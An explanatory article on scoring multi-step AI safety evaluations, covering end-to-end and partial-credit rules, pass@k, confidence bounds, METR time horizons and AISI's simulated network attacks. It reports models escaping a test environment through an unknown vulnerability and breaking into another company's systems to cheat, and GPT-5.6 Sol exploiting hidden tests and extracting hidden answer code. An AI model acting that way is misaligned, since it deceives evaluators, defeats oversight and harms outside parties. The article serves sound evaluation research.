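# How multi-step and multi-part tasks are scored in AI safety evaluations

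## What a score for a multi-step task has to capture

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model is inclined to do such things. An obedient model can still be dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the example of a model that does exactly what a malicious user tells it to do.

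Harm on this scale usually takes many steps. An intruder has to get into a network, widen their access and reach the system that matters, and if they stall halfway they have taken nothing. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced terrorist groups, determined to cause extreme harm, often fail. Evaluators therefore give models long tasks with the same structure and must turn a record of partial and complete successes into a number. Several defensible scoring methods can give very different numbers for the same record.

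### Who runs the tests and what the score decides

Developers test their own models, since they know the design best and have the fullest access. They may also give access to outside researchers, or to an independent auditor who judges whether the model is safe to release. Governments also test models. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023.

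The developer then compares the result with a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, covers the published safety policies of twelve developers. Most of these policies describe capability levels that would pose severe risk and require new protections, and the developers use evaluation results to determine whether a model has crossed one of these levels.

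How much testing a model gets depends on how close it seems to the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a rough order of tests in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Standard benchmarks may be enough to clear a model that is plainly weaker than one already judged safe. For a stronger model, developers test for particular skills whose absence, experts believe, holds attackers back. If the model has those skills, developers may simulate a large part of the attack from end to end, which provides the most direct evidence available but is the most expensive option. A worrying result can lead a developer to add safeguards, tighten security, limit access or hold back a release. Shevlane and colleagues would have the developer delay a planned training run or pause one already under way.

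The people who make these decisions often did not run the test. They may see one figure where the testers saw dozens of transcripts, so they are likely to decide without whatever the scoring rule leaves out. CSIS asks evaluators to state the harmful outcome, the actor, the resources that actor already has and the obstacle the model removes. These details help in interpreting a score, because a step that a novice could complete only with the model's help may be one that a state laboratory could have done anyway.

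### Sequences, parts and routes

In a sequential task, each step needs the result of the last. AISI built one called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI also uses capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the player exploits a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag", but even the expert-level ones test specific skills in isolation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on expert-level challenges 73% of the time but finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, or 69%.

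When a model gets stuck in a sequential task, every later step goes untested. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves attacking industrial control equipment. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

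Written answers and plans have parts instead of stages. A grader can mark the fourth part of a plan correct even if the second is wrong. One wrong part may still make the whole plan useless, and scoring rules differ in how they treat such an error. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge work and not a safety test, gives 0 to any answer that misses a mandatory criterion. An answer that meets all of them gets 0.40, plus up to 0.60 for the optional criteria. The main score in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) is the share of criteria met, so a model that meets nineteen out of twenty gets 0.95 whichever one it missed. The paper adds a separate measure for violations, because a model can meet most of the criteria and still commit a fatal violation.

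Other tasks have a fixed goal but can be completed in many ways. People fill in crosswords in almost any order, and a programmer facing a large faulty codebase could sensibly start in several places. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) uses both examples to explain why a predefined list of steps covers only some of the ways to succeed. Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing tasks that have only one solution path. Every challenge in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), a test of AI agents on capture-the-flag challenges, has a single path, and the checkpoints follow it. Real attackers are not limited in this way, and models can take routes that no list of intended steps would include. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cyber evaluations had found a way out of the test environment through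 a previously unknown vulnerability. According to CSIS, they then broke into another company's systems and obtained information that helped them cheat.

### Runs, steps and rates

A run is one attempt at the whole task, from its start until the model succeeds, fails or runs out of budget. The budget is part of the definition because scores often rise with it. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps of The Last Ones when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). For this reason, METR (2026), a review of capability metrics, treats a score as a function of expenditure. METR also recommends telling the model its budget and its scoring rule, because a worker with a day approaches a problem differently from one with a week.

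A step is a stage of the task that the evaluator can check separately. Many sources call it a milestone. A step attempt is one try at a single step. If the first failure ends the run, a run that fails at the fourth step includes four step attempts. It is easy to count step attempts by mistake when one means to count runs.

The end-to-end score is the share of runs that complete the whole task, so partial progress doesn't count. Partial credit is a score between 0 and 1 for a run or answer that is only partly successful.

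A single step can have two different success rates. The conditional step rate is how often the step succeeds in runs that have passed every earlier step. The isolated step rate is how often it succeeds when the evaluator tests it separately. Testing a late step separately normally means using a prepared start, where the evaluator sets up the state that the earlier steps would have produced and starts the model from there.

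### Ten runs of a five-step task

An invented example shows how far the scores can differ. A model attempts a five-step task ten times. The steps must be completed in order, and each run ends at its first failure. The ten runs complete 5, 5, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 steps.

| Step | Runs that attempted it | Runs that completed it | Share of all ten runs | Conditional step rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
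| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 0.7 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 0.5 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2/2 = 1.00 |

The end-to-end score is 20%. Mean progress, the average fraction of the task completed, is 50%, because the runs completed 25 of a possible 50 steps. (Averaging the fourth column gives the same figure.) Of the 33 step attempts, 25 succeeded, or 76%. The model also solved the task at least once.

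All four correctly describe the same ten runs. A reader who sees only the 76% will think the model nearly always finishes the task. The 20% alone doesn't show that most of the runs that reach the fourth step stop there. The table's perfect rate at step 5 is weak evidence because it is based on only two runs.

### The chain rule

The conditional rates connect the steps to the whole. For any number of steps,

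P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × …

In the example, the product is 9/10 × 7/9 × 5/7 × 2/5 × 2/2. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving 2/10, which is the end-to-end score. The chain rule is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for other numbers too, however strongly the steps influence one another. It gives the probability of completing all the listed steps. If a task has other routes to the goal, the probability of reaching the goal can be higher.

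Using another rate in place of the conditional one leads to errors. If an analyst multiplies the fourth column of the table instead of the fifth, the result is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0126, or about 1.3%, which is roughly a sixteenth of the true share. The figures for steps 2 to 5 already reflect every run that dropped out earlier, so the product counts the same failures repeatedly. It includes the conditional rate for step 1 five times, the rate for step 2 four times, and so on down to the rate for step 5, which appears once.

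The multiplication would be valid if the steps were independent, meaning that each step had the same success rate whether or not the earlier ones had succeeded. The shares in the fourth column cannot meet that condition in a strict sequence, because no run completes step 5 without completing step 4.

Isolated rates are a more tempting substitute because they come from a real test of each step, so the mistake is harder to see. They can be too high or too low. Suppose the evaluator tests step 4 ten times from a prepared start and the model succeeds eight times, perhaps because the prepared state is tidier than the one the model leaves after doing the first three steps itself. Using 0.8 instead of 0.4 doubles the estimate for the whole task, from 20% to 40%.

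*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the opposite case. In a two-step task, success at both steps depends on one hidden factor, which is favourable with probability r and stays the same throughout the task. Each step succeeds with probability r when tested in a fresh run, so an analyst who assumes the steps are independent multiplies the two probabilities to get r². But both steps succeed whenever the factor is favourable, so the true probability of completing the task is r. If r is 20%, the analyst reports 4% instead of 20%.

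Evaluators accept these risks because whole-task success can be too rare to observe directly. If a model succeeds in one run out of a thousand, an evaluator needs a thousand runs on average to see one success. Estimating the success rate from separate steps takes far fewer runs.

### Overstating and understating risk

A score overstates risk if it leads readers to expect harm more often than the model would make it possible, and understates risk if it leads them to expect harm less often. Whether a score is too high or too low depends on what the reader wants to know. In the example, the next run has a 20% chance of finishing the task, so 50% is too high and 1.3% is too low. But 20% is also too low for a reader worried about an attacker who can try ten times. If the runs were independent, that attacker would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

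The same test can overstate a model's ability in some ways and understate it in others. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the result for The Last Ones may overstate what Mythos Preview could do to a well-defended company. AISI also expects that the model would have got further with a larger budget, and in that respect the score understates its ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) finds both problems in benchmarks generally. Tasks specified precisely enough for a benchmark can also be used to train models, which inflates scores, while incidental obstacles that nobody has time to remove lower them.

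On balance, researchers worry more about scores that are too low. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, found that benchmarks often fail to establish a true upper bound on what a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further, stating that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case and that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

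The two errors also lead to different losses. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and fully prevents an attack that would do 20 units of damage, and one attacker will make one run. The safeguard is worth buying if the attack's chance of success is above 5%. If the true chance is 20% but the developer believes the mistaken 1.3%, it skips the safeguard, saving 1 unit but accepting an expected loss of 4. If the true chance is 1.3% but the developer believes 20%, it spends 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of about 0.25. The net loss is 3 units from the first mistake and about 0.75 from the second, and the gap widens as the damage grows.

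The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that developers may err on the side of sending too many models for further assessment, since missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running extra tests. That argument is strongest when a false alarm leads only to another test, and the balance is less clear when a false alarm would keep a useful model from the people who need it. CSIS warns against restricting cyber-capable models too tightly, because the same skills find and repair vulnerabilities, and it wants defenders to have them before attackers do.

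## Pass or fail on the whole task, over one run or many

An end-to-end score counts only the runs that finish the whole task. The evaluator has to decide what counts as success, how to check for it, where to set the cut-off when results are a matter of degree, and how many runs to do.

### From a run to a result

The success condition describes the state the model has to bring about. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets models customer-service tasks in which the model talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a shop's database. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the shop's rules allow either the return or the exchanges, not both. The run succeeds if the final database shows the return and no other change, and if the model's messages contain two required sums of money. Each condition is worth 0 or 1, and the score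 is their product, so missing either one gives 0. The model is free to vary what it looks up along the way and how it words its messages.

A bad run can still meet a condition like this. Yao and colleagues note that a model could issue the return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's rules but leaves the database correct. A good run can also fail if the task has several reasonable outcomes and the checker accepts only one. Yao and colleagues looked for such tasks by running each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examining every task with a low or zero success rate.

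The checker, usually a short program, can also be wrong. When METR revised its suite of software tasks in January 2026, it changed the definitions of 40 of the 170 tasks and removed another 15. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to cheat at, and errors in the scoring program.

Some tasks produce a continuous result, such as how much faster a model makes a program run. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR converts these results to pass or fail using a cut-off score. For HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, the cut-off is the target score that METR gave its human testers. For RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, the testers had eight hours to score as high as they could, and the cut-off is the average score of those who spent seven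 to nine hours. The RE-Bench testers could use AI tools, so their average may be higher than unaided people would reach, which would make the cut-off stricter than intended.

With these cut-offs, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 4% of the time on RE-Bench. When Kwa and colleagues kept the continuous scores instead, their estimate of the length of task the model could complete half the time roughly doubled, from about one hour to nearly two. They think continuous scores provide more information from the eight-hour tasks but overstate what recent models can do, because averaging 0.5 on a task is usually easier than matching human performance in half the attempts.

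### Three ways to combine repeated runs

Models behave differently from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task. The mean success rate is another name for the end-to-end score. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the probability that all k runs succeed. When k = 1, both equal the mean success rate.

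If a model succeeds in c of n runs at a task, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The evaluator then averages over tasks. The formulas take every possible group of k runs from the n that the evaluator made and count the groups with at least one success, or with nothing but successes. In the earlier example of ten runs with two successes, there are 45 possible pairs. Seventeen contain at least one success and one contains both, so pass@2 is 38% and pass^2 is 2%. Putting the observed rate of 20% straight into the probabilities would give 36% and 4%, which are slightly biased. The formulas work only for k up to n, so ten runs give no direct estimate of pass@20.

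Pass@k suits an attacker who can retry easily and needs to succeed only once, while pass^k suits a company that needs its customer-facing model to work every time. A model that succeeds in half its runs at every task has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%, so a safety evaluator who used pass^k would badly understate the risk from retries.

Pass@k can also overstate the risk. Repeated attempts help an attacker only if they can tell which one worked and the failures don't stop them. An intruder knows when they have reached the target system, but someone with ten written plans, one of them sound, may have no way to tell which it is. If the first failed attempt alerts the defenders, the single-run success rate is more relevant.

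*SEATauBench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the mean success rate to measure consistency. This ratio has to be read alongside the mean, because a model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and always fails the rest gets a perfect 1.

### Small success rates and many tries

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in N tries is

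1 − (1 − p)^N

At a 5% success rate, the chance that all 20 tries fail is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one success is 64%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

The p in this formula must be the success rate on the specific task the attacker attempts. Evaluators often have only an average over many tasks, and using that average can give a very different answer. Suppose a model averages 5% because it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others. Someone who picks one of those tasks at random and tries it 20 times still has a 5% chance of success.

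Real results lie between these extremes. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* on a single try. If every task had that success rate, the model would succeed in all eight of eight tries 2% of the time. Yao and colleagues found that it did so about 25% of the time, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found the same pattern. If a task's length alone determined a model's chance of success and the runs were independent, every run would have the same result in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs. The actual figure was 83%.

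METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If the tasks in the mixed third each had a 50% success rate, the mean over all the tasks would also be 50%. With eight tries per task, the model would then succeed at least once on about 67% of the tasks, rather than the 99.6% that the formula gives for p = 0.5. It would succeed all eight times on about 33% of them, rather than 0.4%.

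Applying the formula to an average therefore overstates how much retries help on a typical task. But an attacker who can choose among many targets can look for one that the model always solves. The formula also assumes that every try starts from scratch, so it doesn't cover campaigns in which the attacker keeps progress from earlier tries.

### What zero successes proves

Suppose a model fails all ten runs. Its success rate may still be above zero, because a model that succeeds with probability p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10. The standard upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

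(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

If a model fails all ten runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 26%. At any higher rate, ten straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which could well be close to zero.

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 31% |
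| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

The bound is more worrying when the attacker can retry. At a success rate of 26%, ten tries produce at least one success 95% of the time. The same holds for any number of runs, because the bound is defined as the success rate at which that many runs would all fail 5% of the time. At this confidence level, an evaluator who sees n failures in n runs therefore cannot rule out that an attacker with n tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding. To show that an attacker with 20 independent tries has less than a 10% chance, the evaluator would need 569 runs without a success.

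Pooling six failed runs on each of ten tasks gives 60 failed runs, for which the table gives a bound of about 5%. That bound applies to the average success rate on those ten tasks. If the evaluator wants to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, and runs on the same task nearly always have the same result, the 60 runs amount to little more than ten observations and the bound is again close to 26%.

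### METR's time horizon

METR uses pass/fail results to calculate a model's 50% time horizon, which is easier to interpret than a percentage. This is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than how long the model works. METR notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

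The current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid professionals to do the task and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It uses estimates for the rest. The time data are weakest for long tasks, since METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Each model typically attempts each task eight times, according to a March 2026 note by a METR researcher, although METR's main page now gives six. Every run is a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to the success rates:

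P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the probability of success is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Similar tasks form families, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size so that large families don't dominate the fit. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

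For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of half an hour and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. This gap between the horizons is realistic, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The 80% horizon is the relevant figure for deciding whether to delegate work to the model. If the concern is an attacker with many tries, the 20% chance at eight hours matters more, because a model can be useful for misuse well beyond its 50% horizon.

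Both ends of the curve are less certain than the middle. The fit has only two parameters, so the 20% and 80% horizons are not separate measurements. One of the time-horizon paper's authors explains in a METR post that better results on tasks near the 20% horizon can lower the 80% horizon. He also writes that METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, close to the 299 in the table above, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

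The 50% horizon also has a problem near the top of the suite, where it can fall when a model's results improve. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. When the researcher altered the data so that the model passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point toward longer tasks, where the suite has few tasks to constrain the fit. Removing those failures steepened the curve and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

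A few tasks can also change the result a lot. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench. The previous model, Opus 4.5, never passed one of the RE-Bench tasks, while Opus 4.6 always passed it. A RE-Bench result counts as a pass only if its score is above a cut-off, so a fairly small improvement in the score could produce that jump. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

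Nguyen and Fithian question the shape of the curve. They let difficulty vary more freely with human time and found that it barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted held-out results better than the simpler curve. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

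### Runs in which the model cheats

A trick that satisfies a pass/fail checker gets the same score as an honest solution. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review the flagged runs and settle the scores. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests in one task, and extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer in another. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

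An evaluator can count a run in which the model cheated as a failure, drop it, or count it as a success. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, with two honest successes, two honest failures and four runs in which it cheated. Its success rate is 25% under the first rule, 50% under the second and 75% under the third. If it cheats in all eight runs, the first rule gives 0%, the second leaves nothing to score and the third gives 100%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of rule changed the time horizon by a factor of more than 20.

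| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That is the lowest of the three readings, and it could be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Dropping the runs is neutral only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting cheating as success credits the model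 with work it didn't do. But finding the exploit took some skill, and an evaluator testing whether a model can break into systems may care more about that skill than about the intended task.

All three figures also depend on how much cheating the reviewers caught, because missed cheating counts as success under every rule. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats.

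METR judged the risk mostly on other evidence. It used benchmark results shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Automatic checks and human judgement

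A model can also pass the checker honestly and still produce unacceptable work. METR (2025) compared automatic scoring with a fuller review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tests written by the projects' maintainers 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR also checked each submission for failures in core functionality, test coverage, documentation, formatting and general code quality, and counted it as complete only if it had none of them and a maintainer could merge it without changes. METR reported that the models often wrote working code that could not easily be used as it was, but warned against taking the exact numbers too seriously because the sample was small.

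In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues scored by an automatic checker. They reviewed solutions by models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, along with human-written solutions, which show how often maintainers reject acceptable work by people. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have merged them at a rate 24 percentage points below the automatic score. That means they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

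Human graders also make errors. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade solutions to issues from one of METR's projects, grades from different maintainers correlated at 88% to 91%, while those from outside contractors correlated at only 50% to 60%. A holistic score therefore depends on graders who know the work well, and there may be few of them for dangerous tasks.

How far these results apply to dangerous capabilities depends on why the reviewers rejected the work. Missing documentation matters to someone maintaining the code for years, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from running it once. If faults like that explain most of the gap between automatic and human scores, automatic scoring overstates a model's value to an employer much more than its risk. Code that fails at its main function or breaks something else is a problem for an attacker too, so for those failures the lower human score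 is the better guide to risk.

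## Partial credit for progress through a task

With end-to-end scoring, a run that fails at the first step and a run that fails at the last both score zero. This hardly matters on a short task, but on a task with dozens of steps, models of very different ability can all score zero. Evaluators can use partial credit to distinguish between these models.

Benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools to act over many steps) have given partial credit for some time. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* mentions AgentBoard, which added a progress rate based on hand-written subgoals, and WebCanvas, which scored the key states a model reached while using websites. On Odysseys, a web benchmark, checkpoint scores agreed with human judgement more closely than an overall grade for the run did.

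### Five scoring rules

The simplest rule is the share of steps passed:

score = steps passed / total steps

*The Agent's First Day* (2026), a test of AI agents in workplace scenarios, calculates this for each task and then averages the results. A task with three checkpoints therefore counts as much as one with thirty.

Another rule uses the furthest step reached:

score = position of the furthest step passed / total steps

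When steps must be completed in order, scoring by the furthest step reached gives the same number as scoring by the share of steps completed. The two scores differ when a model finds a way around a step, because the furthest-step rule gives full credit for every step the model skipped.

With weighted checkpoints, step i is worth wᵢ points, and xᵢ is 1 if the run passed it and 0 if not:

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

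*VibeLifeBench* (2026), which tests AI personal assistants over long periods, uses this rule.

An evaluator who wants to reward finishing can add a completion bonus:

score = (1 − b) × weighted share + b × (1 if the run is complete, 0 if not)

Finally, a gate is a condition that a run has to meet before any credit counts:

score = g × weighted share, where g is 1 if the run meets the condition and 0 if not

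In one transport task in *AstroMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate spacecraft, an incomplete delivery earns 0 no matter how well the agent planned the route. *CAP* (2026), a test of agents that work across several websites, uses a tree of criteria in which each level has critical parts, which act as the gate, and non-critical parts.

Two invented runs of a five-step task show how much the scoring rule matters. The steps are worth 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 points. In run A, the model passes steps 1, 2 and 3. In run B, it finds a way around step 2 and passes steps 1, 3 and 4. Neither run completes the task, so both have an end-to-end score of 0.

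| Rule | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Furthest step | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Weighted checkpoints | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Weighted, with a bonus of b = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Weighted, with step 2 as a gate | 0.40 | 0 |

Gates make sense when the rest of the work is worthless without the required part. They are risky in a test of dangerous capabilities, because a model that fails the gate scores 0 even if it could do all the later steps, and a real attacker might get past that point some other way.

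*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), which has the best-known completion bonus, sets models 175 office tasks in a simulated software company and uses b = 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. Because the score is halfway between the completion rate and the weighted share, the weighted share must have been about 48%. Each completed task counts as a full mark, so the model averaged about 26% on the tasks it didn't complete. A reader couldn't work out these figures from the 39.3% alone, which measures neither the chance that the model completes a task nor the amount of work it gets through.

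### Guiding the model through subtasks

Evaluators can also measure progress by asking the model questions along the way. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions and wrote a series of questions for each, leading up to the flag. In unguided mode, the model gets only the task. In subtask mode, it gets the questions one at a time and can answer each only once. The answer to the last question is the flag.

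These two modes give three scores. Unguided performance is 1 if the model finds the flag without the questions. Subtask-guided performance is 1 if it finds the flag with them. Subtask performance is the share of questions it answers correctly. In one run, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the last, so its subtask-guided performance was 1 and its subtask performance was 0.8.

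| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

Each of the three models came first on a different measure, so which model looked most dangerous depended on the measure. The flag results are close, though. One task is worth 2.5 percentage points, and each model had a single attempt.

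Claude 3.5 Sonnet found one flag fewer with the questions than without them. One possible reason is the limit on rounds of action, which Zhang and colleagues set at 15 in unguided mode and 5 per question in subtask mode. A task with five questions therefore allowed 25 rounds in total, but the model could use no more than 5 on any one question. The gap between the guided and unguided scores reflects this difference in limits as well as the value of the questions.

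The two scores also correspond to different attackers. Someone who already knows how the attack should go can ask the model the right questions in the right order, which is close to subtask mode. A novice who can describe only the goal is closer to unguided mode. No model working without guidance solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes when it was given guidance.

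Later evaluators often used Cybench without the questions. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, jointly tested OpenAI's o1, and the American institute counted only flags. The model found 35% of them with one try and 45% with ten tries. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of the cost of security agents, also scores each challenge right or wrong and averages over three runs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports a single-try success rate of around 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that level, flags are enough to tell models apart, whereas in 2024 most models scored close to the bottom of the scale.

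### The Last Ones

AISI reports both full completions and steps completed for The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The simulation starts after the attacker has gained access to the network and runs from reconnaissance to full takeover. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AISI researchers, scores each run as the proportion of the 32 steps completed. The model gets feedback on whether it has finished the whole task, but not on partial progress.

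Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten runs but never finished. GPT-4o, a much older model that AISI ran with a tenth of the budget, never finished either. If only completions counted, both models would score zero. No model finished until Mythos Preview did in April 2026, but the step average had already shown that models were getting halfway through the attack.

The average number of steps completed doesn't show how often a model finishes the task. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, for a total of 220. Ten runs that each stopped at step 22 would give that total, but so would six runs that completed all 32 steps and four that stopped at step 7. The share of runs that finish can't exceed the average share of steps completed, because each finished run counts as 100% in that average.

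For Mythos Preview, AISI published both the average number of steps completed, 22, and the number of complete runs, three out of ten. The three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 steps completed in total. The other seven runs completed 124 steps, an average of nearly 18 each, which is a little over half of the task's 32 steps. Individual runs may therefore not have been close to the average of 22.

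This also changes how the comparison with Opus 4.6 looks. The averages differ by six steps, which sounds like a model getting somewhat further each time. If the three complete runs had stopped where the other seven did, however, the difference would have been less than two steps. Most of the gain came from runs that went all the way. (The comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, because it removes its three best runs and none of Opus 4.6's.)

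AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 runs, while the later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10. Each run has 32 steps, so those six complete runs alone bring Mythos Preview's average to at least 19 steps. When a model finishes this many runs, the number of completed runs becomes a more useful measure than the average number of steps, because it can still rise from 6 to 10 while the average is already approaching its maximum.

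AISI plots the average against the number of tokens used and adds a band from the worst run to the best. The band shows whether any run has finished, but not how many. These curves are most useful for a model that never finishes. If its step count is still climbing when the budget runs out, more tokens would probably take it further, while a flat line suggests something is blocking it. McFadyen and colleagues, like METR, therefore want evaluators to report results across a range of budgets.

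Some parts of these curves are based on few runs. AISI ran Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 fifteen times each up to 10 million tokens but only five times up to 100 million. A model's average can shift at 10 million tokens just because ten runs drop out, and AISI marks that point on the chart.

The 32 steps also all belong to one simulated network, so they provide much less evidence about other networks than 32 separate tasks would. AISI has only two of these simulations, which it calls cyber ranges. It excludes them from its estimates of how fast the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing.

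### Two scores for the same model

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of office and professional computer work, provides the same pair of scores for 108 tasks. The tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and emails, including one that arrives while it is working.

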